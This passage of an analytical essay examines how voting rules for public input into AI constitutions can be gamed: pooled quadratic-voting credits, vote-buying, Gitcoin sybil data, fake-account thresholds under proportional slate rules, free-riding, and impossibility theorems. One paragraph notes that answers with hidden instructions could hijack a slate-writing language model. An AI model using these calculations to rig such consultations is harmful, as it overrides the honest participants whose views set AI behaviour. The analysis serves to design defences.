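A group can get around the rule that each extra vote on a statement takes more credits than the last, even without fake accounts. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite statement. Voting alone, each gives their favourite 10 votes. If all ten spread their credits evenly over the ten favourites, each person casts 3.16 votes per statement, and every statement gets 31.6 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) works out the case of two voters, who each gain a factor of √2.

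The gain comes from buying only low-cost votes, since a person's first vote on a statement costs one credit but the tenth costs 19. The group can also use this to save credits. If each member casts one vote on each favourite, every favourite still gets 10 votes, and each member spends 10 credits instead of 100. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) uses a similar test for collusion, which is met when the members rearrange their votes without changing the totals, nobody loses, and at least one person gains.

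Pooling could let a small group decide more than its share of the ballot. Suppose the ten join 100 honest participants on a ballot of 50 statements, and the honest participants spread their credits evenly. If 60 of them oppose a statement and 40 support it, it is behind by 28.3 votes. Ten votes from one member acting alone would not be enough to pass it, but 31.6 from the pool would. The ten could therefore pass all ten of their favourites, a fifth of the ballot, although they are only 9% of the voters.

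Pooling credits helps groups with different aims, such as several campaigns that each want one line in an AI's constitution. A bloc whose members all want the same statement gains nothing from pooling, because they would already have put all their credits on it. Identity checks would not stop voters from pooling, just as they would not stop any other bloc.

An attacker could also buy a little support from each of many people. If 100 people each spend one credit on the attacker's statement, it gets 100 votes. Each person still has 99 credits, which buy 9.95 votes instead of 10, so they have little reason to refuse even a small payment. *DAO Decentralization* (2023), a study of blockchain organisations, finds that quadratic voting can make bribery cheaper. It adds that this depends on how people respond, because those who take the vote seriously may ask for more once their votes carry more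 weight.

### Would a pool hold together?

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, argues that collusion is unlikely to do much damage in a large population. A pool may have to be big to have much effect, its members are tempted to cheat each other, and other voters may respond by buying more votes. A large group is also easier for the authorities to detect. A later version appeared in *Public Choice* in 2017.

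Weyl illustrates the argument with California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. Three to seven of the most extreme voters could distort a vote of that size by colluding, if nobody suspected them and they all kept their agreement. The number rises to nearly 100 in one important case once Weyl accounts for the temptation to cheat on the agreement. If the public expects collusion and votes accordingly, a group would need about a thousand people to do serious damage.

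Weyl also considers fraud in which one person poses as several. In a population the size of California's, one or two dozen identities could be enough for the fraud to work if nobody expects it, but it would take hundreds of thousands if others do. These figures come from approximations, and Weyl is at least 90% confident in the results on collusion and fraud but has not fully proved them.

Each member of the pool of ten has a reason to cheat. If one member secretly puts all 100 credits on their own favourite, that favourite gets 38.5 votes instead of 31.6. The other favourites drop to 28.5, just above the 28.3 they need. If a second member does the same, the remaining eight favourites get 25.3 votes and fail. A pool of strangers could easily fail this way.

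This protection depends on members being unable to check each other's votes. If votes are public, the pool can expel anyone who cheats, and a buyer can pay after seeing the vote. The economist Robin Hanson raises the problem of paid votes in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, but worries most about people coordinating their votes. A contributor to the online discussion *quadratic voting and collusion* points out that voters must be unable to prove how they voted, so anonymity alone isn't enough. Someone who votes at home, for example, can let another member watch.

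Secret votes make detection harder for outsiders, though the convener may still see the data. Pooling also makes people with strong views look moderate, because each of the ten members casts about three votes on each of ten statements, while an honest enthusiast casts ten votes on one. The convener might notice ten identical ballots, but members could vary theirs slightly without losing much.

Weyl's other limits are weaker in a consultation. A consultation with a few hundred participants has far fewer voters than California, so a much smaller pool can affect the result. Other participants can't respond to a pool they don't know about, and even if they knew, they couldn't buy more credits. Weyl suggests that governments could make collusion illegal and reward whistle-blowers, but a convener can do little more than exclude people. Whether a convener should always do so is also unclear, because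 campaigns for different causes form open alliances in ordinary politics, and many people would regard an agreement to support each other's statements as a fair compromise.

### Fake donors at Gitcoin

The best evidence of how people exploit a quadratic rule comes from Gitcoin, a platform that has used *quadratic funding* since 2018 to share out money for open-source software and other public goods. The method adds up the square roots of the donations to a project and squares the total. One donation of $100 gives the project $100, while four donations of $25 give it (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = $400. Gitcoin pays the difference from a fixed pool, scaling the subsidies to fit, so anyone who splits a donation between accounts can take money from other projects.

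Gitcoin looked for fake donors after each round and stopped counting their donations. Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* gives the results for five rounds:

| Round | Donors flagged as sybils | Share of donations from flagged donors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 12 | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| 13 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| 14 | 35.9% | 28.0% |
| 15 | 23.1% | 33.5% |

The shares depend partly on how Gitcoin searched for sybils. In *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12*, Bernardineli (2021) estimated that 26.3% of round 12 users were sybils, or 16.4% without those Gitcoin had excluded by hand. The search was also expensive. According to Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*, 25 people carried out 6,000 evaluations in round 12 for a total of $26,350.

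After Gitcoin removed the suspected fake accounts in round 15, funding fell by more than $1,000 for each of 26 projects and rose by more than $1,000 for each of 68. Gitcoin took this as a sign that a few bad actors had been diverting money from many projects.

A consultation on AI behaviour pays nothing to the author of a winning statement, so it would probably attract fewer fakes than Gitcoin did. But faking support would be cheaper, because a consultation gives participants free credits, while Gitcoin's fake donors had to give real money, typically eight donations of about $1.60 each in round 12.

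Real people produced some of the most lopsided results. *Mitigate Quadratic Funding Inequality with a Progressive Tax System* describes a round on another platform, HackerLink, in which one project received over 70% of the votes and 95% of the subsidy. Most of its support came from a community the project had mobilised, not from fake accounts. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) reports that six of the eight volunteer round managers interviewed at Gitcoin said quadratic funding rewarded the most popular projects too heavily.

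### Discounting people who vote alike

Gitcoin responded by giving less weight to donors who behave alike. An early version, used in its seventh round, reduced the subsidy for pairs of donors who supported the same projects. In late 2023, Gitcoin introduced a method that Miller and colleagues call connection-oriented quadratic funding.

Ordinary quadratic funding adds 2√(a × b) to a project's subsidy for every pair of donors who give it a and b dollars. The new method pairs groups instead of individuals. For groups g and h, it totals the donations from people in g but not h, totals those from people in h but not g, and takes the square root of the product of the two totals. People who belong to both groups add nothing for that pair. Gitcoin treats everyone who gave to a particular project as a group, and weights each member by the share of their donations that went to that project.

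Suppose ten fake accounts each give $1 to the same project and nothing to any others. Before scaling, ordinary quadratic funding adds a subsidy of $90, while the new method adds nothing because all ten accounts belong only to the same group. If each account also gives $1 to a different project of its own, the subsidy rises to $45, but the attacker spends twice as much. If these side donations are only 10 cents each, the subsidy is about $8.

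An earlier design would have been much easier to fool. It grouped two donors only if they had supported exactly the same projects, so a few tiny donations to other projects could make every fake account look different. Miller and colleagues report that Gitcoin discarded it for this reason.

Organisers chose the new method, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of the 38 rounds that Gitcoin hosted after introducing it. All eight managers thought it distributed money better. One of the researchers worked part-time at Gitcoin, and there was no comparison of how many sybils succeeded under each method. Gitcoin calls the effect on sybils "large (though not complete)" in *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, and it combined the method with Passport, its system for checking that donors are real people.

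To apply the discount to quadratic voting, Miller and colleagues set the number of votes for a statement to the square root of the funding it would have received if the credits had been dollars. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) suggests this general approach for decisions about AI alignment.

The discount would work well against the pool of ten. If the voters on each statement are treated as a group, the ten members belong to exactly the same groups, so their pairs add nothing. Each favourite then has only the 100 credits the members put on it, which count as √100 = 10 votes, the same as if each member had voted alone. The members could regain some of the advantage by varying their ballots. If each put 5 credits on every favourite and 50 on a different decoy that nobody else voted on, each favourite would get 16.6 votes, still far fewer than 31.6.

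The discount also affects honest people who agree with each other. The 40 who put all their credits on liberty would have 63 votes instead of 400. Suppose each of the 60 opponents put 10 credits against liberty and the other 90 on a different statement of their own. If the convener calculated the votes for and against separately, the opponents would keep 180 of their 190 votes and liberty would fail, so the discount would remove the protection that quadratic voting was supposed to give the 40.

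One of Gitcoin's round managers also noticed that the method penalises people who independently conclude that the same projects are good. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* therefore advises against using it in tight-knit groups. A convener could define the groups by region or age instead of by votes. This would avoid penalising a minority whose members are spread across those groups, but it would also fail to penalise people who pool credits across them.

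### How exposed was Inclusive.AI?

The Inclusive.AI team used quadratic voting to decide how an image generator should respond to prompts such as "A nurse helping a CEO", which tend to produce gender stereotypes. Participants divided tokens among four options: keeping the current model, using more information about the user, learning the user's preferences, or adding tags to the request. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 177 people who were either from the Global South or blind and living in the United States.

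Participants rated quadratic voting as fairer than weighted ranking, in which votes rise in direct proportion to tokens. Sharma and colleagues also claim that quadratic voting gave marginalised people more influence than one person, one vote would have. But the experiment had no one-person-one-vote condition, and all the participants came from underserved groups, so it couldn't test how a marginalised minority would fare against a majority.

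Half of the conditions used the 20/80 distribution of tokens. Among 100 people with 10,000 tokens, 20 would then have 400 each and 80 would have 25 each. If everyone spent all their tokens on one option, the 20 would cast half of the votes despite holding 80% of the tokens, because casting n votes takes n² tokens. But if each of the 20 could split their tokens across 16 accounts of 25, they would cast 80% of the votes, the same as their share of the tokens.

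The voting platform described in *Inclusive.AI*, by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, had little protection against fake accounts. People signed in by email, and anyone holding voting tokens could vote. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, Facebook and direct messages, and chose people by their answers to a screening survey. This gave them some control over who took part, but the $40 reward gave people a reason to sign up twice. With 18 to 27 people in each condition, two or three duplicate accounts would have made up about a tenth of the voters. The researchers left stronger identity checks, such as biometrics or physical ID, to future work, and report no attack.

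The platform also had no specific defence against pooling. Participants discussed the options in online forums before voting and could have made agreements there. The system kept a transparent record of votes under pseudonyms, so members who knew each other's pseudonyms might have been able to check that everyone kept to the deal. In the project report, the team acknowledges that "it's so hard to suppress a black market for vote trading". The team notes that language models voting on people's behalf could be prevented from trading, but the participants in this experiment were human.

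The risks would be greater if the system were open to everyone. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), a later study of Inclusive.AI, proposes adding it to ChatGPT as a plugin so that users can challenge the model's answers. With no researcher selecting participants, someone with several email addresses could get several budgets. A personhood credential, which proves that an account belongs to one distinct human, could prevent that.

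## Do proportional slates limit what an organised group can take?

Quadratic voting let the camp of 40 win the one statement it cared about most, but gave it no say on the others. A proportional slate rule gives each large enough group a share of a fixed-length list. This limits how much of the list one group can take, but it gives a share to any large enough group of fake accounts too.

### What a group can claim

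Participants approve as many statements as they like, and the rule picks k statements. With n participants, a group of n/k people is large enough to claim one place. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) turned this idea into a minimum standard in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. A slate provides *justified representation* if, in every group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement, at least one person approves something on the slate. With 100 participants and ten places, the standard applies to any ten people who all approve the same statement.

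This guarantee is weak, because the slate may still contain nothing that the other nine people approve. A stronger version covers larger groups. If 30 of the 100 participants agree on three statements, the slate must include at least three statements that the same member of the group approves. A bloc of 30 who vote identically is therefore guaranteed three places.

Picking the most approved statements can violate even the weak promise. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) gives an example with nine voters and three places. Five voters approve a, b and c, and the other four approve only d. The three most approved statements are a, b and c, so four of the nine voters get no statement they approve.

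*Proportional approval voting* (PAV), which Thiele proposed in the 1890s, picks the slate with the most points. Each voter adds 1 point to a slate for the first statement on it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. In Peters's example, a, b and c score 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 9.17, while a, b and d score 5 × 1.5 + 4 × 1 = 11.5, so PAV includes the four voters' statement, d.

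Under the *method of equal shares*, as described in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025), each voter starts with a budget of k/n and each statement costs 1. A statement's supporters split its cost as evenly as their budgets allow, and the rule always selects the statement that requires the smallest payment from each supporter.

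In the example, everyone starts with 1/3. The five voters buy a for 0.20 each, which leaves them with 0.67 in total, too little for b. The other four buy d for 0.25 each. Nobody can afford a third statement, so the convener needs another rule to fill the last place.

Suppose each camp in the worked example approves ten statements of its own and none of the other camp's. If the slate has ten places, PAV and equal shares both give six to the camp of 60 and four to the camp of 40. Picking the ten most approved statements gives all ten places to the camp of 60.

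### How many accounts a place takes

An attacker now adds x accounts that approve one statement nobody else wants. The new accounts also enlarge the pool, so x must satisfy x ≥ (100 + x)/10, or x ≥ 11.1. Twelve is therefore the smallest number of accounts that guarantees the statement a place, however the honest participants vote.

The exact number of accounts a group needs depends on the quota. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, study the Droop quota, under which a group needs just over n/(k + 1) people. PAV meets this stricter standard, so eleven accounts are enough under PAV. Equal shares does not meet it on its own, but does if a method called sequential Phragmén fills the leftover places.

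Even fewer accounts may be enough when honest votes are scattered. If the 100 participants formed twenty groups of five, and each group approved only its own statement, six accounts backing another statement would win it a place under PAV.

The table uses the earlier example of two camps with ten statements each. The attacker's accounts all approve the same ten statements, which no honest participant supports.

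| Accounts added | Places won, ten most approved | Places won, PAV |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 25 | 0 | 2 |
| 61 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 |

The proportional rule, PAV, makes it easier to insert one statement but much harder to take over the list. An attacker would need 601 accounts to win all ten places under PAV, about ten times as many as under the most-approved rule. The attacker also gains less by joining an existing camp. If 21 fake accounts voted with the camp of 40, that camp would win the whole list under the most-approved rule, but would only go from four places to five under PAV. Clone statements don't help much, because each copy on the slate uses up part of its supporters' share.

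The number of accounts needed to guarantee a place rises with the number of participants, so with 1,000 honest voters it would increase from 12 to 112. It falls as the list gets longer. If Anthropic had chosen 75 principles with a proportional rule, and all 1,002 participants had voted on everything, 14 fake accounts would have been enough to guarantee a place.

### Nobody gets a veto

Under group-aware consensus, eight accounts in the smaller camp could block a statement with 95% and 90% support in the two camps. Under PAV, eight accounts that reject the same statement have no effect, because the rule counts only approvals. Under equal shares, they slightly reduce everyone else's budget, which may leave more places for the fallback rule to fill, but the supporters of a popular statement still have more than enough budget to elect it. To remove a statement, an attacker has to fill its place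 with another one, and the statement that drops off will usually be the weakest on the list.

Honest minorities lose their veto too. Kraiczy and colleagues illustrate this with 60 voters who approve 17 candidates. The other 40 voters strongly object to seven of these, don't mind the other ten, and have ten favourites of their own. A proportional rule that counts only approvals gives the 60 voters six places on a ten-place slate. Approvals don't record which of the 17 candidates the other 40 voters object to, so all six places may go to candidates they oppose.

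Kraiczy and colleagues propose two ways to handle negative votes, and mention the Anthropic experiment as a case where people cast them. In the first, keeping out a disliked candidate counts as much as electing a liked one, so a group that blocks many candidates may elect fewer. Voters may then waste influence blocking candidates who had no chance of winning. In the second, blocking doesn't reduce a group's claim to places, but opponents impose a "virtual tax" on a candidate, so its supporters must use more of their influence to elect it. Fake accounts could impose this tax on a rival's statement.

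*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) proposes a rule meant to let a majority block what it disapproves of while giving small groups little power to block. The rule measures a group's strength against the number of people who approve the candidate. A group of s people among n has the least veto power when everyone else approves, at s/(n − s). In that case, ten people in a hundred have a veto power of 0.11, and fifty have the full power of 1. The rule would weaken the eight-account veto, but it would also reduce the veto power of a camp of 40 to 0.67.

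The lack of a veto matters most when the slate becomes binding rules. In a summary of public opinion, one strange statement out of ten does little harm, because readers can see that it represents a small group. In a constitution with ten principles, training would draw that statement about 10% of the time and apply it to people who never supported it. Twelve accounts could therefore add a rule that all 100 honest participants reject. A convener could require majority support for every statement, but in the worked example this would also remove all four statements representing the group of 40.

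### Slates from free text

PAV and equal shares choose from existing statements. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed a process in which a language model writes the statements from participants' free-text answers. In the trial with 100 people and five places, it worked as follows:

1. The model writes several candidate statements for clusters of like-minded people.
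2. It predicts how each person would rate each candidate, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").
3. The process picks the candidate whose 20th-highest predicted rating is best, and assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings.
4. It sets those 20 people aside and repeats the steps with the rest.

If the model's answers are perfect, the process provides *balanced justified representation*. This means that each statement represents an equal share of the participants, and no group of n/k people would all rate another statement at or above some level while each rating their assigned statement below it.

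The trial asked US residents about abortion. A second sample of 100 people then rated the five statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each. Of the 100, 84 felt that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A slate that GPT-4o wrote in one go did almost as well, at 78. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, reports that the team had also produced a five-statement slate on how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

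The slate on abortion contained three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one in between. This is a fair picture of a divided public, but a model couldn't follow all five as rules. The process deliberately treats each statement as a complete viewpoint, so its output suits a report on public opinion better than a constitution.

With five places and 100 honest participants, 25 fake accounts would be guaranteed a statement. That figure assumes the model interprets everyone's answers correctly, but in a test on real ratings its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. Fish and colleagues warn that the process needs hardening against malicious input, such as answers with hidden instructions to the model, before high-stakes use. If such an attack worked, one account might be enough to get a statement onto the slate.

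One proposal is to let participants vote on the finished slate alongside statements that participants wrote themselves. The convener would not adopt the slate if those votes showed that it had ignored a large enough group. This check would catch a slate that left out a united group, but it could miss an inserted statement if the people whose place it took didn't agree on an alternative.

### When people vote on only some statements

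Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, treat a Polis conversation as an election with incomplete ballots. In Taiwan's consultation on ride-sharing, participants voted on about 5% of the 197 comments on average. A convener therefore can't directly see whether ten people who like one comment also like another that is already on the slate.

Their adaptive method keeps a provisional slate, shows it to new participants alongside other promising statements, and swaps a statement when it estimates from the votes that this would raise the PAV score. They tested several versions on 13 Polis datasets, filling in missing votes with predictions and removing comments that more than 60% approved. Each simulated participant voted on 20 comments. In 83% of cases, the best version reached a score high enough to guarantee the stronger form of representation. Picking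 the most approved comments fell short of that score in 38% of cases, even with every vote available, although a slate can miss the score and still be representative.

When earlier votes determine which statements are shown next, early voters influence what later voters see. An attacker whose accounts voted first could make a rival's statement look unpromising, much as early passes in Polis can make later voters less likely to see a statement. Halpern and colleagues assume that each new voter is drawn at random from the population, but an attacker who chooses when to vote would violate that assumption.

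Choosing the questions in advance would stop voters from influencing what others see, but for some slate lengths, such a method provably needs a number of voters that grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. A convener could instead invite people in a random order, which would make it harder for an attacker's accounts to arrive first.

### Hiding support for a popular statement

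Proportional rules also reward *free-riding*, a kind of strategic voting that needs no fake accounts. PAV gives less weight to voters who already have a statement they like on the slate, so people can gain by pretending not to like a statement that will win anyway.

Suppose six people choose two statements. Two approve a and b, three approve a and c, and one approves only a.

| Slate | Score with honest votes | Score if the first two hide their support for a |
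|---|---|---|
| a and b | 7 | 6 |
| a and c | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| b and c | 5 | 5 |

Honest voting elects a and c. If the first two people approve only b, PAV elects a and b, the two statements they wanted. If the three supporters of c also approve only c, PAV elects b and c and leaves out a, the only statement that all six people honestly approve.

Consultations on AI offer many chances for this, because people agree on so much. Suppose both camps in the worked example approve five shared statements, such as one on honesty, and each also approves ten statements of its own. One extra participant approves only the shared statements. PAV then fills ten places as follows:

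| Who hides their support for the shared statements | Shared | From the 60 | From the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| The 40 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| The 60 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Both camps | 0 | 6 | 4 |

If the 40 vote honestly, they get only one place for their own statements, because PAV counts the five shared ones towards their share. If they hide their support for the shared statements, they get four. If both camps hide their support, none of the shared statements is selected. Each member of the larger camp then gets six statements they like and each member of the smaller camp gets four, compared with nine and six under honest voting.

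The risk depends on what people know about each other's votes. Sinay and Gonen (2026), in *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, ask when free-riding under PAV is safe, meaning that it can't make a voter lose a statement that would have won if they had voted honestly. With 100 voters and ten places, a voter who knows that ten others will approve only one particular statement can safely leave it off their own ballot, because it is certain to win a place. Knowing eight ballots or fewer is never enough. A union branch or campaign group could easily know how ten of its members will vote.

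Sinay and Gonen propose a version of PAV that reduces a voter's weight more slowly. The jth approved statement on the slate counts d/(j + d − 1) instead of 1/j, so with d = 2 the second counts 2/3 instead of 1/2. With d = 2, 100 voters and ten places, a voter who knows 14 ballots or fewer can never free-ride safely. A group also needs twice as many people for a guaranteed place, so an attacker needs 25 fake accounts instead of 12. An honest minority of 15 in the original pool of 100 would also lose its guaranteed place.

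### Peters's theorem

No choice of weights can remove this conflict completely. In 2018, Peters proved that a rule that takes approval votes and always returns a single slate cannot be both proportional and strategyproof. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their views. The theorem applies when there are at least three places, more candidates than places, and a number of voters that divides evenly by the number of places.

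The theorem uses very weak versions of both requirements. Proportionality only protects n/k voters who all approve one candidate and no one else, in elections where any two ballots are either identical or have no candidates in common. Strategyproofness only rules out voters gaining by leaving approved candidates off their ballot, where a gain means keeping every approved winner and adding another. A correction in 2020 added a third condition, that candidates with no approvals don't win when enough others have support.

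Peters found the core of the proof with a computer search, but people can check it by hand. Three voters fill three places from four candidates. The first approves a and b, the second only c, and the third only d. A proportional rule must elect c and d, and we can assume that the remaining winner is a. Peters then changes one ballot at a time, and at each step the requirements leave only one possible slate. At the end, the third voter approves a and d, but the rule elects a, b and c. If this voter hides their support for a, the ballots are the same as at the start, and the rule elects a, c and d, which includes both candidates the voter approves.

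The computer search found rules that meet both requirements in small elections where the number of voters doesn't divide evenly. A convener could hardly rely on this, because Peters also shows that the conflict returns under the stricter Droop quota once there are at least k² voters, or 100 for a ten-place slate. The theorem doesn't hold in this form for slates with only two places, but the six-person example shows that PAV is still open to free-riding there.

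Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, prove that a similar conflict arises in elections where people approve whole parties. They then consider a weaker requirement, that people who approve none of the winners can't gain by misreporting. Most of the common rules fail even this. Chamberlin–Courant, which counts only whether each voter has at least one approved winner, passes, but it can underrepresent large groups. In an example by Sinay and Gonen, six of ten voters get only one of five places.

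The theorem doesn't show how often manipulation benefits a voter. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), a survey of the field, describes an experiment that measured how often at least one voter had a reason to misreport their preferences. Rules closer to picking the most approved candidates were less open to manipulation than proportional rules.

Proportional rules can also be sensitive to small changes in the ballots. Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat (2025), in *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation*, cite an earlier finding that one extra approval can change every winner under PAV. They propose choosing at random among proportional slates, so that one changed ballot shifts each candidate's chances only slightly. Their main guarantee limits the shift to roughly k³/n for k places and n voters, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten places and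 a few hundred voters, that limit is more than 1, so it guarantees nothing. A random choice would also let a dishonest convener repeat the draw until it liked the result, unless outsiders could watch.

### Shares of a model's answers

Proportionality can also apply to how often a model gives each kind of response. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method that uses people's choices between pairs of responses. If 60% prefer one response and 40% the other, standard training without regularisation leads the model to always give the first, whereas their method would have it give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%.

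With more than two responses, the share of people who rank each one first can't be worked out from pairwise choices. For each response i, the method uses uᵢ, the share of people who choose it over its strongest rival. No more than this share can rank it first, because those who do would choose it in every comparison. The model then gives response i with probability uᵢ divided by the sum of all the u values.

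Kim and colleagues prove a limit on what a group can gain by misreporting its other preferences. If a share w of the participants rank a response first, and its level of support is u, they can raise its probability to at most:

u / (u + 1 − w) ≤ (1 + w) / 2

For a group with 12 of the 112 accounts, w is 10.7%. If nobody else prefers the group's response to its strongest rival, u is also 10.7%, and the group gains nothing by misreporting. If enough others prefer the response to raise u to 30%, the limit is 25%. The simpler limit on the right would allow 55%, so it offers little protection against small groups.

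In an experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, manipulation by one group made its favourite 6.1 percentage points more likely to be chosen, on average, under standard training. With a version of the new method that leans somewhat towards majority preferences, the gain was 0.09 points. The fully proportional version made less popular choices, which beat random ones 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training.

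The limit applies to lying about preferences, not to adding fake accounts, which count towards w like any other participants. Twelve fake accounts that report the attacker's true preferences could still get the attacker's favourite into roughly one answer in nine. That may be acceptable when people disagree about a model's tone, but not when the favourite is a dangerous answer that everyone else rejects.

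## Is there any rule that cannot be gamed?

Peters's theorem applies only to proportional rules, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves little room to prevent strategic voting by giving up proportionality. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it separately in the 1970s. It covers rules that pick one winner without using chance, when there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, list three properties that no such rule can combine: every option can win, more than one voter's ranking counts, and nobody can ever gain by misreporting their views.

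The theorem proves only that somebody could gain in some situation, which may be rare. It is easy to construct one, though. Suppose the camp of 60 in the worked example splits over a compromise between liberty and the common good:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Liberty | Compromise | Common good |
| 25 | Compromise | Common good | Liberty |
| 35 | Common good | Compromise | Liberty |

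If the option with the most first choices wins, liberty wins with 40. But if six supporters of the compromise vote for the common good instead, the common good wins by 41 to 40, and those six get their second choice instead of their last.

Instant runoff voting removes that temptation but gives voters a different reason to vote dishonestly. With honest votes, the compromise drops out first and the common good wins by 60 to 40. If eight liberty supporters put the compromise first, liberty has only 32 first choices and drops out instead. The compromise then wins by 65 to 35, and those eight prefer it to the common good. In a closer contest, one person could change the result alone.

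### Two options, one scale or one voter

Simple majority is strategyproof when there are only two options, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. A Polis conversation looks like a series of two-option votes, since people vote on each statement separately. It is strategyproof too if each statement has its own pass mark and people's views on one statement don't depend on whether another passes. A fixed-length list doesn't meet the first condition, because voting down a rival statement frees a place for one you prefer. The second condition isn't met if, for example, someone wants the AI to answer every question, but only if it also warns about dangers.

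Reducing a choice among several options to two also gives power to whoever picks the two. If a convener offered only liberty and the common good, the common good would win, even though the compromise would beat either one in a direct vote.

A rule can also be strategyproof if it only has to handle certain kinds of views. Views are *single-peaked* if the options lie on a line and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite. The rule that picks the median voter's favourite is then strategyproof. In the example, the order is liberty, compromise, common good, and the median voter wants the compromise. A liberty supporter who votes honestly is already on the liberty side of the median, so a false vote could only push the result further from liberty.

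The median rule suits questions with a numerical answer. Suppose five people rate how cautious a chatbot should be at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average and the median are both 4. If the person who wants 6 claims to want 10, the average rises to 4.8 but the median stays at 4. The same kind of exaggeration can shift the average ratings that OpenAI's researchers used in CoVal. But views on a whole constitution don't fit on a single scale, and in Taiwan's consultation on Uber, even views on one company didn't fit on one.

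The last way to prevent strategic voting is to draw one voter at random and adopt that person's favourite principle. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, so voters do best by naming their true favourite. Liberty would have a 40% chance of winning, the common good 35% and the compromise 25%. This method gives minorities a fair chance, but it can also select a principle that 99 out of 100 people reject.

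The guarantee also covers only a single draw. If a convener drew 75 people and let each add one principle, someone who wanted honesty on the list but expected others to add it could name something else. Letting one person write the whole list would remove that incentive, but few people would accept the result as public input. Slightly weaker requirements don't help much. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) shows that a rule must be close to drawing a voter at random if it treats all voters alike, satisfies a weaker form of strategyproofness, and almost never picks an option that everyone likes less than another.

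### Why duplicate accounts are harder to stop

None of these rules stops anyone from voting twice. Under the median rule, 21 fake accounts would make liberty the winner, the same number as under simple majority with two options. Under the random draw, an attacker's chance of winning equals their share of the accounts.

A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can ever gain by casting extra votes. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identified every false-name-proof rule that treats all options alike and never makes anyone better off by not voting. Such a rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or flips a coin between them if the voters disagree.

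With two options, the most responsive of these rules picks the option that all voters prefer, if there is one, and otherwise flips a coin, even if the vote is 100 to 1. In the three-option example, voters disagree about every pair, so each option wins a third of the time and the 100 ballots have no effect.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, prove that adding an exact copy of a ballot must leave the result unchanged, which explains why the rule has to be so unresponsive. The copy can't help the person who cast the original, because people could then gain by creating fake accounts. It can't hurt that person either, because the copy might come from an honest voter with the same views, who would then do better by not voting.

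The same is true of every further copy, so a rule that ignores the number of accounts must give votes of 60 to 40 and 99 to 1 the same result as a vote of 1 to 1. If the rule treats both options alike, that result has to be a coin flip, regardless of the size of the majority.

A convener adopting a set of principles might be willing to treat "adopt" and "reject" differently. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite an earlier result for this case, which assumes that people judge each principle separately. If every possible set of principles can win, a rule that is both strategyproof and false-name-proof must adopt each principle either when at least one person votes for it or only when everybody does. One account can therefore insert a principle under the first threshold, while one account or one honest dissenter can veto it under the second.

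Even these rules fail when people care about combinations of principles. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule can then meet all five of these conditions: it resists duplicate votes, never leaves anyone worse off for voting, treats all principles alike, allows any set of principles to win, and uses only each voter's favourite set.

### Making extra votes expensive

Conitzer's result assumes that extra accounts cost nothing. Wagman and Conitzer gave each extra vote a cost c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. When both options have some support, their best rule for two options picks the leader with probability

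½ + c × (votes for the leader − votes for the other),

up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote then raises the voter's chance of winning by no more than it costs.

If an account costs $3, as in the estimate for Community Notes, and winning is worth $300, then c is 0.01. With 60 votes for the common good and 40 for liberty, the common good wins with a probability of 70%. If winning is worth $3,000, the probability falls to 52%. A convener would have to set c for the attacker with the most to gain, who may be a company.

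In a large electorate, the margin is usually big enough for the majority to win with near certainty. But this protection disappears when attackers share the cost of fake accounts. If 40 liberty supporters split the price of one, each pays 7.5 cents. A rule that also resists groups that do this would give the common good only a 50.4% chance of winning in the $300 case. Wagman and Conitzer show that if c is 0.1 and each side has at least a third of the voters, this rule picks the minority's option at least 40% of the time in very large electorates. They later allowed for arbitrary costs (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014).

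### Assuming a limited share of fakes

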